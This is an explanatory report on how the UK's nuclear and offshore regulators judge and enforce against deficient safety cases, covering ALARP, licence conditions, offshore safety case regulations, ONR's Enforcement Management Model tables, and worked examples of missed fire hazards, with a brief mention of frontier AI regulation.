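# Enforcement after a deficient safety case in UK nuclear and offshore regulation, and what it implies for frontier AI developers

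## Safety cases, the two regulators and their powers

A safety case is a document, or set of documents, in which the operator of a hazardous activity argues from evidence that the activity is acceptably safe. British law requires one for nuclear installations and for offshore oil and gas installations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates nuclear safety, civil nuclear security and safeguards (accounting for nuclear material) in Great Britain. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety more widely, including offshore. Both can act against an operator whose safety case is poor or who departs from a good one, with powers that range from advice to criminal prosecution. Some people outside the two industries are also interested in the arrangement as a possible model for regulating frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose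 AI models.

### What a safety case contains

*The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* require an offshore safety case to show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, has assessed the likelihood and consequences, and has taken or will take suitable measures to control the risk. A major accident includes a fire, explosion or loss of well control with a significant potential to kill or seriously injure. The case must also show that the operator's management system can ensure that it complies with the law and controls its contractors satisfactorily, and that someone sufficiently independent of the system audits it.

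A nuclear safety case has to justify safety in every phase of an installation's life, from design to decommissioning. The argument can be very specific. At Heysham 2 and Torness, two ageing power stations, the graphite bricks that form the reactor core have begun to crack, and fragments could obstruct the movement of fuel. *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* under the Convention on Nuclear Safety (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 2026) describes test-rig experiments, which suggest that gas flow can easily carry small fragments but that these hardly hinder the fuel. Large fragments would hinder it more but are very unlikely to move. The operator, EDF, is using this evidence in a revised safety case for running the reactors until they close, and it continues to monitor the cores.

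The nuclear safety case also sets the limits within which the plant may run. The licence term for these limits is "operating rules", though ONR notes in its guidance that licensees use other names, such as technical specifications. An operator can still breach these limits, as happened at Hartlepool power station in October 2024, when staff let the pressure in a reactor fall below the minimum for the protection settings then in force. Control room staff noticed the problem, but nobody followed the technical specification, which required putting all the protection channels into their tripped state.

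### Why the operator writes it

The offshore regime grew out of the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, fire and explosions destroyed the large North Sea oil production platform and killed 167 people, according to HSE's evaluation of the law that followed. Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that a leak of condensate, a light liquid hydrocarbon, had caused an explosion that knocked out the main power supply and the control room. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published 106 recommendations on 12 November 1990 and criticised both the platform's operator, Occidental, and the Department of Energy's safety inspectorate. The government accepted his conclusions in Parliament the same day. Under the new approach, the operator would keep the primary responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive safety case, which the regulator would continuously review (Hansard, 1990).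 Cullen also wanted a single offshore safety regulator, in a separate division of HSE (Barrell, 1992), so the Department of Energy lost that role. The first offshore Safety Case Regulations took effect on 31 May 1993.

Goal-setting regulation rests partly on the view that the company running a plant is best placed to control its risks. It also avoids the need for a large set of detailed rules for each type of nuclear site, from power stations to fuel factories and waste stores. Each operator chooses how to meet the goals and remains responsible if its methods fail.

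The company that writes the safety case also has the strongest interest in a favourable conclusion, and both regimes try to compensate for this. An offshore operator must have an independent verifier examine the equipment on which protection against a major accident depends, and must keep a note of any reservations the verifier expresses. A nuclear licensee must consult a nuclear safety committee of at least seven people, at least one of whom is independent of its operations. If the licensee intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell ONR and give its reasons. These are checks on the company, and the regulators apply their own tests to decide whether the finished case is good enough.

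### Dutyholders and the ALARP standard

Regulators use the term "dutyholder" for the person or company with a legal duty. On a nuclear site this is normally the licensee, although contractors and individuals can have duties too. Offshore, it is the operator of a production installation or the owner of a non-production installation, such as a mobile drilling rig. Crown bodies must obey the same safety law, but no one can prosecute them, so ONR issues them non-statutory notices and can formally censure them.

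Many of the duties require the dutyholder to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually speak of risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and treat the two phrases as the same test. The test weighs the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, that a further safety measure would involve, and is weighted towards safety. ONR's enforcement policy (2020) states that a dutyholder must take an available safety measure, and bear the cost, unless the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk averted. Suppose a measure costs £2 million and would prevent harm valued at £1 million. ALARP might well require it even though ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not obviously grossly disproportionate, and the policy gives no ratio at which the line falls.

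In practice, a dutyholder usually starts from relevant good practice rather than such a calculation. Following good practice is often enough to satisfy the law, because the people who wrote the standards had already considered what was reasonably practicable. Where no standard fits, or the demonstration of safety is complex, the dutyholder must show that the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. The duty continues even at levels of risk that regulators regard as broadly acceptable. ONR will sometimes tolerate a short-term rise in risk to achieve a larger reduction later, which matters at old sites where clearing a hazard means disturbing it. The courts ultimately decide what is reasonably practicable, though ONR concedes that the concept is legally untested for nuclear security, as opposed to safety.

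### The nuclear regime

Installing or operating a reactor without a nuclear site licence is an offence under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, punishable by up to two years in prison. ONR grants the licence to a corporate body for an indefinite period and attaches 36 standard licence conditions (LCs). Most of them set a goal and require the licensee to "make and implement adequate arrangements" for reaching it. ONR then inspects those arrangements by sampling.

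Three conditions in ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017) bear most directly on safety cases. LC 14, on safety documentation, requires adequate arrangements for producing and assessing them. LC 15 requires arrangements for reviewing and reassessing them periodically, and ONR can also direct a review of its choosing. LC 23, on operating rules, is more demanding. For any operation that may affect safety, the licensee must produce an "adequate safety case" showing that the operation is safe and identifying the necessary limits, and must keep within those limits at all times. A licensee can therefore breach these conditions by having a poor system for writing safety cases, by producing a poor case, or by operating outside the limits set in a sound one.

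None of these three conditions makes ONR's acceptance of a safety case a general requirement for operating. ONR controls selected steps through permissioning, under which an activity may not begin or continue until ONR agrees to it. The conditions on construction, commissioning and modification require the licensee's arrangements to divide the work into stages where appropriate, and ONR can require its consent before the licensee moves from one stage to the next. ONR assesses the safety case for a key activity before permitting it. The licence for Sizewell C, a power station planned for the Suffolk coast, took effect in May 2024, but the company must still seek permission at key stages of construction and commissioning. EDF did not need such permission for its recent decisions to run four older stations for longer, but it does need a valid safety case for every day it operates them. The Department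 for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that ONR told EDF several cases at each station would probably need updating.

The security counterpart to the safety case is the security plan. Under the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, the person responsible for a nuclear site must have a plan that ONR has approved, and the site's arrangements must conform to it at all times.

The nuclear regime may soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025 examined the whole framework, and ONR notes in its annual report for 2025/26 that the government has responded to it. ONR writes in its corporate plan for 2026/27 that the review points to a "radical reset".

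### The offshore regime

An offshore installation may not operate until the competent authority has accepted its safety case. The operator of a production installation must submit the case at least six months before operations start. The owner of a drilling rig or other non-production installation must submit it at least three months before the date they intend to move the installation into place. A revision that makes a material change to the case has no effect until the authority accepts it. The dutyholder must review the whole case thoroughly within five years of its first acceptance and at least every five years after that.

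The competent authority for oil and gas is HSE and the Secretary of State acting jointly, while HSE alone is the authority for carbon storage and offshore hydrogen. The joint authority now works under the name Offshore Major Accident Regulator. According to HSE's *Name change for the offshore competent authority*, it is a partnership between HSE, which handles health and safety, and the Offshore Petroleum Regulator for Environment and Decommissioning, a unit of the government's energy department that handles environmental law.

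Once the authority has accepted a safety case, the 2015 Regulations oblige the dutyholder to follow the procedures in it that may affect health, safety or the environment. A dutyholder that fails to do so commits an offence, but has a defence if following the procedures would have been worse for people's safety in the circumstances and there was no time to revise the case.

### The purposes and the measures of enforcement

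ONR uses the word "enforcement" broadly, to cover all dealings between a regulator and dutyholders, those on whom the law places duties. Its policy gives enforcement three purposes: to make dutyholders deal immediately with serious risks, to secure lasting compliance, and to hold to account those who break the law, including directors and managers who fail in their responsibilities. Inspectors can combine measures, because one measure seldom achieves all three. For example, stopping a dangerous job removes the immediate danger but may not correct the bad management that caused it, and a fine punishes the company without fixing the problem. Under ONR's *Enforcement Management Model (EMM)*, the framework its inspectors use to reach a proportionate decision, an inspector who has dealt with an immediate danger must then ask whether lasting compliance needs further action and whether to consider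 criminal proceedings.

The main measures are these:

| Measure | Who issues it | Does it bind? | Is breaching it an offence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, spoken or written | ONR or HSE inspector | No | No |
| Enforcement letter, naming a breach and a date for correcting it | ONR inspector | No | No, though the underlying breach may be |
| Improvement notice, to remedy a breach by a set date | ONR or HSE inspector | Yes | Yes |
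| Prohibition notice, to stop an activity that risks serious personal injury | ONR or HSE inspector | Yes | Yes |
| Direction under a licence condition or the security regulations | ONR | Yes | Yes |
| Refusal of permission, or of acceptance for an offshore safety case | ONR; offshore competent authority | Yes | Yes, if the dutyholder goes ahead |
| Direction to revise an offshore safety case, or suspension of the case | Offshore competent authority | Yes | Yes |
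| Prosecution | ONR or HSE in England and Wales; the Procurator Fiscal in Scotland | The court's sentence binds | Does not apply |

Refusal of permission does not quite belong on this list, because ONR leaves permissioning out of its enforcement model. ONR reasons that a dutyholder asking for permission has not yet started the activity, so the proposal has not yet put anyone at risk. A refusal can still cost the company more than a notice.

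ONR does not have to start with advice and work through the table in order. Under its policy, there is "no hierarchy" among its powers, and it may prosecute without prior warning and without trying anything else first where the circumstances and the evidence justify it. An inspector who finds people in danger can stop the work immediately. In late 2023, ONR responded differently to two failures at EDF stations. It sent an enforcement letter after gas circulators, which help to cool the reactor, failed at Torness for the second time that year, and it served an improvement notice after a steam valve burst at Heysham 1.

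Enforcement can still escalate in steps when a company does nothing. An enforcement letter has no legal force of its own, but ONR warns that a dutyholder who ignores one is likely to face stronger action. Persistent failure to respond to advice can also lead to stronger action. The first enforcement action depends on the risk and on how clear the broken standard was, and later steps depend a good deal on how the company behaves.

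## Deciding whether a poor safety case is a breach of the law

Before choosing between advice, a notice and prosecution, an inspector has to work out whether the dutyholder has broken the law at all, and if so which part of it. A poor safety case is not always an offence. Much depends on when the fault arose and what the dutyholder has done since. Four situations call for different responses, and each has its own legal basis:

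| Situation | Offshore rule (2015 Regulations) | Same rule in the 2005 regulations | Main nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case submitted for a new activity is inadequate | Regulations 16, 17 and 18 | Regulations 12, 7 and 8 | Permissioning under the licence conditions |
| An accepted case has gone out of date | Regulations 23 and 24 | Regulations 13 and 14 | LC 15 and LC 23 |
| The dutyholder does not run the plant as the case describes | Regulation 28 | Regulation 16 | LC 23 |
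| The case was misleading when the regulator accepted it | Regulation 28, and the general offence of making a false statement | Regulation 16, and the same general offence | LC 23, with ONR's policy on false information |

The older numbers matter because HSE wrote its most detailed enforcement advice on offshore safety cases for the 2005 regulations. Those regulations now apply only in internal waters such as river estuaries and sea lochs, where HSE is the sole regulator. HSE's *Thorough Reviews*, a guidance page on the periodic review of safety cases, says the principles are broadly the same under both sets of regulations.

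A hypothetical oil platform can illustrate all four situations. It has a pump that handles condensate, the kind of liquid that leaked on Piper Alpha. If the pump leaked and the condensate caught fire, the flames could reach the stairs the crew would use to get to the lifeboats.

### An inadequate case for a new activity

Suppose that the platform has not yet started production and the operator submits a safety case that leaves this fire out. The operator has committed no offence. HSE explains in a guidance note for inspectors, *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, that under the 2005 Regulations it is an offence to operate an installation without an accepted safety case, but not to submit a case late or incomplete. The 2015 Regulations work in the same way. The main effect of a late submission is to delay the end of the six-month wait before production can start.

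The law can be lenient about the document because it controls when the activity starts. Under the 2015 Regulations, a production installation begins to operate when drilling from it could first release petroleum, or when petroleum first comes aboard through a well or pipeline, whichever is earlier. Before then, there is no petroleum from a well or pipeline on board to catch fire. People may already be living on the platform while contractors finish it, but the rest of offshore safety law protects them from the time the first significant part of the structure reaches its location.

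ONR leaves permissioning out of its enforcement model for much the same reason, but it says only that the proposal poses no risk "in itself at that point". If an application to modify a plant reveals an unanalysed fire hazard in the plant as it runs today, that hazard is a present risk and an inspector can put it through the model. A run of poor applications might also suggest that the licensee's arrangements for producing safety cases are inadequate, which would breach LC 14.

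HSE, by contrast, applies its enforcement model to permissioning regimes, including the offshore one. But it tells inspectors to decide the outcome of a safety case assessment using separate assessment guidance, not the model's table for administrative breaches. So in practice, neither regulator uses an enforcement table to judge a submitted case.

#### HSE's criteria for acceptance

HSE's legal adviser regards three criteria as a reasonable basis for deciding whether to accept an offshore safety case:

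- For hazards that could cause a major accident, there is no evidence on the face of the case that the dutyholder is breaking safety law, apart from trivial matters. If there is such evidence, the case must contain an improvement plan for each failure.
- The case contains all the factual information that the regulations require.
- The demonstrations that the regulations require are not deficient.

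A demonstration is deficient if any one of four things is true:

- The management system that the case describes is unlikely to ensure compliance with the law.
- The arrangements for audit are unlikely to achieve what a safety audit is for.
- The dutyholder has identified hazards or assessed risks so poorly that its decisions about managing risk probably lack a valid basis.
- Further measures to reduce risk are reasonably practicable.

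The condensate fire most obviously falls under the third ground. If the operator chose the position of the stairs without considering the fire, its decision had no sound basis. Under HSE's 2006 *Assessment Principles for Offshore Safety Cases (APOSC)*, the dutyholder should use a systematic process to find all reasonably foreseeable major accident hazards and the events that could trigger them. It should also describe every major accident scenario, including those that may affect only a few people. The operator therefore could not justify the omission on the ground that only two or three workers depend on those stairs.

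The fourth ground applies to an operator that has analysed the fire well but done too little about it. If a fire-resistant wall around the pump would be reasonably practicable, a case without one is deficient however good its calculations are. This ground still applies even though the 2005 regulations dropped an earlier requirement to demonstrate that risks from major accidents were as low as reasonably practicable. Dutyholders instead had to demonstrate compliance with the relevant safety law. HSE insisted that the change did not lower the standard, since the primary legislation already requires dutyholders to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. Regulation 16 of the 2015 Regulations keeps the wording about compliance, so the reasoning still holds.

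The first criterion allows some unfinished work. If an operator admits that the stairs are unprotected and includes a plan to build the wall, the regulator could still accept its safety case. The operator would then have to carry out the plan.

#### "Show" rather than "prove"

HSE reads "demonstrate" as "show" rather than "prove". It infers that information that appears sufficient should normally be enough, and that assessors should use professional judgement rather than scrutinise everything at length. HSE was interpreting regulation 12 of the 2005 Regulations, but regulation 16 of the 2015 Regulations uses the same verb. Regulation 16 asks for "sufficient particulars", limited to what the dutyholder could reasonably be expected to address at the time.

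There is a good argument for this reading. Nobody can prove that a rare accident will not happen, and an authority that tried to verify every calculation would come to share responsibility for the design. HSE says explicitly that acceptance is a matter of professional judgement and does not mean that the installation is safe. However, a plausible case with a false premise can then be accepted. The reading is less help to an operator that has left something out altogether. A credible analysis of the condensate fire may be enough even if an expert could dispute parts of it, but an operator whose case never mentions the fire has shown nothing about it.

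The assessment procedure gives the operator chances to put this right. According to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator's *Framework Diagram* (2021), staff carry out an initial review by day 15 and return a case that has little prospect of acceptance. Specialists assess the rest, and a decision is due by about day 90 for a drilling rig or other non-production installation and day 180 for a production installation. If a specialist notices that the case omits the fire, they raise an "assessment issue". The regulator's *Competent Authority Portal ('CAP') Industry User Guidance for Safety Cases* (2025) says specialists do this when information is absent, inadequate or inaccurate and there may be a gap in the measures against a major accident. The regulator can refuse to accept the case until the operator resolves the issue. On our imaginary platform, the operator would add the analysis, and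 perhaps the wall, without any enforcement action.

But if the operator begins production while the issue is still open, it is operating without an accepted case, which is an offence even if the case turns out to be excellent. HSE's usual starting point for this breach is an improvement notice, but it tells inspectors to consider prosecution as well.

### An accepted case that has gone out of date

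Now suppose the case was complete when the authority accepted it, because the platform had no condensate pump, but the operator installs one three years later. Regulation 24 requires a dutyholder to revise its safety case "when appropriate", which includes when there is a material change to the installation. Under the 2005 regulations, HSE advised that a dutyholder could start work on a major modification before HSE had accepted the revised case, but that using the modified plant before acceptance would breach the duty to conform to the case. The same reasoning fits the 2015 Regulations, because the old case remains in force until the authority accepts a material revision.

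A case can also go out of date when nothing on the platform has changed. For example, engineers may have believed that a pump fire would burn out within minutes until new tests showed that it could last for an hour. The thorough review that regulation 23 requires every five years is meant to identify such problems. HSE expects reviewers to take account of changes and new knowledge since acceptance or the last review, and to consider how the demonstrations might be improved. The reviewers should be suitably qualified and the team should have some objectivity, for example by including staff who neither operate the installation nor maintain its safety case. The dutyholder must send the authority a summary within 28 days of finishing the review.

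Acceptance of a material change does not restart the five-year review period, because the authority assesses only the parts of the case that the change affects. The case lasts for the lifetime of the installation, so it does not expire at the end of the period. An operator that misses the review deadline breaches regulation 23 even if the case has nothing wrong with it. An operator that holds the review on time and finds the fire must then revise the case. Enforcement is harder if the review is on time but overlooks the fire, because an inspector would have to argue that the review lacked the thoroughness the regulation requires, or rely on a different duty.

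The authority can direct a thorough review without waiting five years. HSE is most likely to do this if it suspects that the installation does not match its safety case, or that the dutyholder is running a different management system from the one it described. The authority can also direct the dutyholder to revise particular parts of the case. It must explain why it thinks each revision is necessary and allow at least 28 days.

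The Offshore Major Accident Regulator tells assessors that they need not reassess information it has already accepted, so a fire hazard that everyone missed in the original safety case could go unnoticed through several revisions. The thorough review is the main scheduled opportunity to find it, and the operator carries out that review itself. The regulator may inspect the review, but its online portal issues no outcome letter, and an operator that hears nothing need do nothing more. The regulator's silence after a thorough review is therefore much weaker evidence that a safety case is sound than its original acceptance was.

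#### Periodic review of nuclear safety cases

ONR gives its inspectors examples of how a nuclear licensee can fall short of LC 15, the condition on periodic review:

| Grade | ONR's examples for LC 15 |
|---|---|
| Absent | The licensee completely fails to deliver a periodic and systematic review, or does not clearly define the scope of the work it has done. |
| Inadequate | The review repeatedly fails to identify shortfalls in the case; or a key part of the assessment is so weak that internal assurance must have failed; or the licensee does not make declared safety-significant improvements on time. |
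| Minor | The licensee does not deliver a number of minor improvements it had already identified, or the review has small inconsistencies or gaps in its scope, targets or written summary. |

The grade affects the regulator's response, which can range from advice to a legally binding order. Under the examples, a licensee can produce thousands of pages and still be graded "absent" if it has not made clear what it reviewed. Late improvements are graded "inadequate" if they are significant for safety and "minor" if they are not.

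The nuclear equivalent of the condensate fire would be a cable fire that could disable two cooling pumps at once. A periodic review that missed it would not necessarily be "inadequate" by ONR's examples, which refer to multiple missed shortfalls or a significant weakness in a key part of the assessment. But the licensee also needs an adequate safety case under LC 23 for the operation itself, and ONR expects that case to demonstrate that risk is ALARP. The licensee could therefore be in serious breach of LC 23 even if its periodic review seemed acceptable.

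### A plant not run as its case describes

In the third situation, the safety case deals with the condensate fire properly. It describes a deluge system that would cool the stairs with water and a procedure for the crew to test the system every month. An inspector finds that nobody has tested it for six months. Although the document is sound, the operator has breached regulation 28, which requires it to follow the procedures and arrangements in the current safety case that may affect safety.

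HSE tells inspectors to use this duty for significant departures from the safety case, not for oversights or details that pose no serious risk. A test carried out three days late would probably fall below that threshold, but going six months without testing the only system that protects an escape route would meet it. Inspectors must also check that they are using the latest version of the case, since an apparent breach may be a change that the operator has already made properly.

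Dutyholders sometimes find that they cannot follow their own safety case. HSE says they should set realistic limits from the start and submit a revision if the arrangements need to change. It advises against exempting them from the duty to conform. It also tells inspectors to challenge a dutyholder that blames a contractor and claims compliance is outside its control merely because it does not manage the installation day to day.

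*Enforcement Notice No. 33/2019* (2019) concerned a related document, the corporate policy for preventing major accidents. It was an improvement notice against Petrofac Facilities Management, which was responsible for a well operation on the drilling rig Transocean Leader. The company had failed to implement its policy and had not set up suitable monitoring to check that it was effective. The notice was issued under Regulation 7, which covers these policies.

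On nuclear sites, LC 23 is the equivalent provision for operating limits. ONR takes a similar view of site security plans, grading maintenance of the plan as "absent" if the arrangements on paper bear little or no resemblance to those in use.

### A case that was misleading when accepted

Finally, suppose the operator knew about the fire. Its consultants had modelled it and calculated that the stairs would fail within ten minutes, but managers removed the analysis before submitting the case. The authority then accepted the case.

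Acceptance is vulnerable to misleading cases because, as HSE acknowledges, it rests on the information in the case and on any clarifications and amendments during assessment. Nobody verifies the contents. HSE treats an intentionally inaccurate or misleading case as a serious contravention because the basis for acceptance was wrong. It gives this advice under the duty to conform. That makes most sense where a case describes protection that never existed, such as a wall that nobody built, because the platform cannot conform to that description. The 2015 Regulations also bring in the offences in the Health and Safety at Work Act, which include knowingly or recklessly making a false statement when supplying information that the law requires. For nuclear sites, ONR's policy is to consider prosecution where someone has wilfully supplied false information, or intended to deceive, about a matter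 that gives rise to significant risk.

If neither the operator nor the assessors thought of the fire, the omission was an honest mistake, and the sensible course is to have the case revised and to check the protection on the platform. An inspector could not tell such a mistake from deception by reading the safety case, which would be identical either way. The difference is what the company knew when it submitted the case, so the evidence is likely to be in earlier drafts, consultants' reports and internal messages.

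### When a weak argument hides a real hazard

Some faults in a safety case are more than paperwork errors. Both regulators have a separate enforcement route for requirements that do not themselves control risk, such as the duty to notify the regulator of an incident, and ONR does not usually consider prosecution for breaches of these. That route suits a review summary that arrives a week late, but not a safety case that leaves out a fire scenario.

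ONR's own examples show how an inspector could go wrong. For the safety reports required at major-hazard sites on land, ONR classes as "minor" any shortfalls in details and demonstrations that need further work to confirm that adequate precautions are in place. An inspector who classed the missing fire as minor might only advise the operator to improve the report. But nobody would know whether adequate precautions were in place until someone did the further work.

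The inspector has to look at the plant, because a safety case may fail to mention a fire-resistant wall protecting the stairs either because the operator forgot to describe it or because there is no wall. If the wall is there, revising the case may be enough. If it is not, the crew could be trapped, and the operator may also be breaching the separate offshore regulations on preventing and limiting fires. HSE therefore tells inspectors to work out the risk gap for every breach that is not purely administrative. The risk gap is the difference between the risk they find and the risk that would remain if the law were met.

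In July 2024, HSM's *HSE issues human error warning to offshore firms* (2024) reported that HSE had served an enforcement notice on the oil company Apache. In the inspectors' opinion, the company had not fully considered human factors in its plans to prevent a fire. HSE's concern was with safety-critical tasks, which could start a major accident or make one worse. If an analysis is incomplete because it ignores how people might get such a task wrong, there may be no safeguard against the error.

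An operator that discovers such a gap cannot rely on the authority's acceptance of its case. If one of its activities significantly increases the risk of a major accident, regulation 29 requires it to reduce that risk to ALARP, if necessary by suspending the activity until the risk is under control. It must tell the authority within 24 hours of taking those measures. On the imaginary platform, the operator might have to shut down the condensate pump well before it finishes rewriting the safety case.

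## Choosing the enforcement level with the ONR and HSE models

After finding a breach, an inspector must decide how strongly to respond. Without a common method, one inspector might raise a missing fire analysis in conversation while another might serve a notice for it. ONR and HSE each use an Enforcement Management Model (EMM) to keep such decisions consistent. The inspector works through a series of steps, reads a suggested response from a table, and adjusts it to the circumstances.

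HSE had made its model public by 2002. ONR inherited that model when it became a statutory corporation in April 2014, and replaced it in 2018. Mark Foy, then ONR's chief nuclear inspector, explained in a letter to a nuclear site's stakeholder group that HSE's version did not cover all of ONR's powers or the particular risks of the nuclear industry (Foy, 2018, *ONR Enforcement Management Model*). ONR's current version is Issue 5.6, from December 2025, and HSE's latest is version 3.2, from 2014.

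### ONR's model step by step

Inspectors apply the model's principles in all their work, but ONR expects them to work through it formally only when they might take action stronger than advice. One significant failing, or several smaller ones together, may lead them to consider such action. An amber or red inspection rating is a common trigger for formal use of the model, and the inspector then tells the dutyholder that ONR will apply it to the findings.

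#### Immediate danger

The inspector should first deal with any risk of serious personal injury by stopping the dangerous work, after consulting a specialist if they are unsure what to do. A spoken instruction is usually enough. If it is not, the inspector serves a prohibition notice, which can take effect later if an abrupt stop would itself be dangerous, as it might be in a chemical process.

There is no table for this step because the inspector has to act on the spot. Afterwards they return to the model and consider whether the bad management behind this danger could be putting people at risk elsewhere on the site.

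#### Risk level

The inspector then grades the risk by asking how bad the harm could be and how good the controls are.

The consequence is "serious" if the failing has caused or could cause death, major injury, significant radiation exposure of the public or significant civil disruption. It is "significant" if the harm is less severe, such as a temporary disability. It is "minor" if there would be no permanent harm to workers, no harm to the public and no civil disruption. For example, ONR classes a whole-body radiation dose above 100 millisieverts as serious and a dose above three tenths of a legal limit as significant. A worker's dose that is much higher than expected but below three tenths of the limit is minor.

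Controls are "acceptable" if the dutyholder has identified the key ones, has procedures for them and supervises their use, so that harm is only a remote possibility. They are "weakened" if some controls exist but standards have slipped and harm is possible. They are "absent or inadequate" if the dutyholder has not implemented or recognised key controls and harm is probable. ONR combines the two grades as follows:

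| Consequence | Acceptable controls | Weakened controls | Absent or inadequate controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious | Nominal | Substantial | Extreme |
| Significant | Nominal | Moderate | Substantial |
| Minor | Nominal | Nominal | Moderate |

A plant that could cause a catastrophe therefore counts as a nominal risk if its controls are acceptable. This makes sense for enforcement because the model measures how far the dutyholder falls short of the required standard, not how hazardous its business is.

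The references to likelihood, which ONR added in a recent revision, fit major nuclear accidents badly. Such an accident is very unlikely in any given year, even at a badly run reactor, so an inspector who took "probable" literally could hardly ever grade the controls against one as absent, however many were missing. It makes more sense to give more weight to the other part of the definition, whether the key controls exist.

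Security does not raise this difficulty, because the government requires the industry to assume that a physical or cyber attack is certain. Inspectors judge a site's defences against a set of assumed threats, called the Design Basis Threat, which is based on how much risk the government will accept rather than on current intelligence. The inspector has to judge whether an attacker could exploit the weakness.

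#### Benchmark standard

The next step is to ask how clearly the dutyholder could have known what to do. ONR expects stronger action when a company has ignored a well-known rule than when there was little guidance to follow. It sorts standards into three grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defined | The standard prescribes what to do and leaves no alternative | The rule in LC 13 that a nuclear safety committee must have at least seven members |
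| Established | The standard sets a clear goal but leaves the method open | A licence condition that requires "adequate arrangements", read with ONR's published assessment principles |
| Interpretive | The standard offers examples of how to meet a duty, often unpublished | An approach that is widely accepted among dutyholders |

A single document can contain standards of different grades, so the inspector has to look at the particular requirement. ONR's *Enforcement* (2024), an earlier issue of the model, had a table that assigned a grade to whole Acts and sets of regulations. ONR later removed the table because an internal review found that it led inspectors to oversimplify.

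The 2024 issue also classed a site's approved security plan as a defined standard, which put any departure from the plan in the strictest column of the enforcement table. The test is now how much freedom the dutyholder has to decide how to comply. If a plan prescribes a particular measure, a departure from it would probably still fall in the strictest column, because the site has no choice about how to comply.

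#### Baseline enforcement level

The risk level and the grade of standard together give the baseline enforcement level. ONR defines this as the lowest level of enforcement necessary to secure compliance:

| Risk level | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretive standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Notice, direction or licence power; consider prosecution | Notice, direction or licence power; consider prosecution | Notice, direction or licence power |
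| Substantial | Notice, direction or licence power | Enforcement letter | Enforcement letter |
| Moderate | Enforcement letter | Advice | Advice |
| Nominal | Advice | No action | No action |

The table can only prompt an inspector to consider prosecution, which has its own tests of evidence and public interest.

For legal requirements that do not themselves control risk, the inspector skips the risk matrix and grades how far the dutyholder has complied:

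| Extent of the failure | Defined standard | Established standard | Interpretive standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent: no compliance at all | Notice, direction or licence power | Notice, direction or licence power | Enforcement letter |
| Inadequate: substantial failings | Enforcement letter | Enforcement letter | Advice |
| Minor: little effect and easy to correct | Advice | Advice | No action |

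ONR has recently made this second table stricter. In January 2024, a complete failure to meet an established standard led to an enforcement letter, but now it leads to a notice or direction.

#### Dutyholder factors

The baseline takes no account of who the dutyholder is. The inspector now considers the dutyholder's record of inspections and related incidents, and whether ONR has given it advice or taken enforcement action on similar matters before. They also consider its general compliance in the area, any serious harm that has already occurred, and how confident they are that it will put things right. Finally, they consider whether it broke the law deliberately to save money.

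These factors can raise the response above the baseline but never lower it, so a good record protects a company only from escalation. A single poor rating does not automatically raise the level, and ONR leaves the inspector to judge what is proportionate.

#### Strategic factors

The inspector then considers the wider effects of the proposed action, which can raise or lower the response, even below the baseline. The main consideration is the public interest. ONR suggests that inspectors ask what a reasonable person would expect of the regulator, and whether it could justify the decision at a public inquiry. Inspectors also check that the action would protect vulnerable groups, produce lasting compliance and broadly match what other regulators do in similar circumstances.

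Some of these factors exist because strict enforcement can backfire. For instance, a rigid security rule might make a site less safe by slowing an evacuation. Delaying one activity can also increase risk elsewhere, outside the dutyholder's control.

#### The record and the review

The inspector writes up the reasoning in an Enforcement Decision Record, which is compulsory whenever formal enforcement is a realistic possibility, and may ask a colleague to review it. The record then goes to the Head of Regulation, the senior inspector in charge of that area of work, who makes the decision.

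The Head of Regulation can choose a response below the baseline, but must record the justification. Another senior specialist, usually the head of profession for safety, security or safeguards, then reviews it independently. In 2024, when ONR went below the baseline, it called the company's senior managers to a "holding to account" meeting by default. The current issue makes that meeting optional and adds the independent review.

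ONR's examples of when to go below the baseline include a site under enhanced regulatory attention (closer supervision than usual) that already has its own enforcement strategy, and a major improvement programme that several formal actions at once might disrupt. A poor record can therefore count against a company as a dutyholder factor, but also lead to a milder response if it has put the company under a special strategy. There is a reasonable case for this, since managers answering five notices may have little time to fix the underlying problem. But the worst performers could end up being treated more gently than the tables suggest, which is presumably why ONR requires a second senior opinion.

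### A worked example: the missing cable fire

In the earlier example, a nuclear safety case overlooks a cable fire. The cables for two cooling pumps run side by side through a room, so a single fire could disable both pumps. An inspector finds smoke detectors and a trained fire crew, but no fire-resistant barrier between the cables. The reactor has another means of cooling that would last several hours, so the inspector sees no need to shut the reactor down immediately.

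A prolonged loss of cooling could release enough radioactive material to trigger the off-site emergency plan, and ONR lists harm of that kind as serious. The detectors and the fire crew would reduce the danger but not remove it, so the controls are weakened. A serious consequence with weakened controls makes the risk substantial.

The relevant legal duty, LC 23, requires an adequate safety case but does not prescribe how to analyse a cable fire. The inspector therefore uses ONR's published safety assessment principles, which are an established standard. A substantial risk judged against an established standard leads to an enforcement letter.

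Now suppose that two years ago ONR advised the licensee to look at the separation of its cables, and the licensee did almost nothing. Its inspection history in this area is poor, and the inspector has little confidence that a letter would change anything. These dutyholder factors would justify raising the response to an improvement notice or a direction, even though the fire is no more dangerous than before, because the licensee has shown that it does not respond to milder measures.

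The baseline also changes with the condition of the plant and the clarity of the standard:

| Controls found on site | Standard | Risk level | ONR baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | Established | Substantial | Enforcement letter |
| Weakened | Interpretive | Substantial | Enforcement letter |
| Weakened | Defined | Substantial | Notice, direction or licence power |
| Absent | Established | Extreme | Notice, direction or licence power; consider prosecution |
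| Absent | Interpretive | Extreme | Notice, direction or licence power |
| Acceptable | Established | Nominal | No action |

If the room has no detectors and the fire crew has no plan for it, the controls are absent and the risk is extreme. The inspector would start from a notice or direction and consider prosecution, even if the licensee had a clean record.

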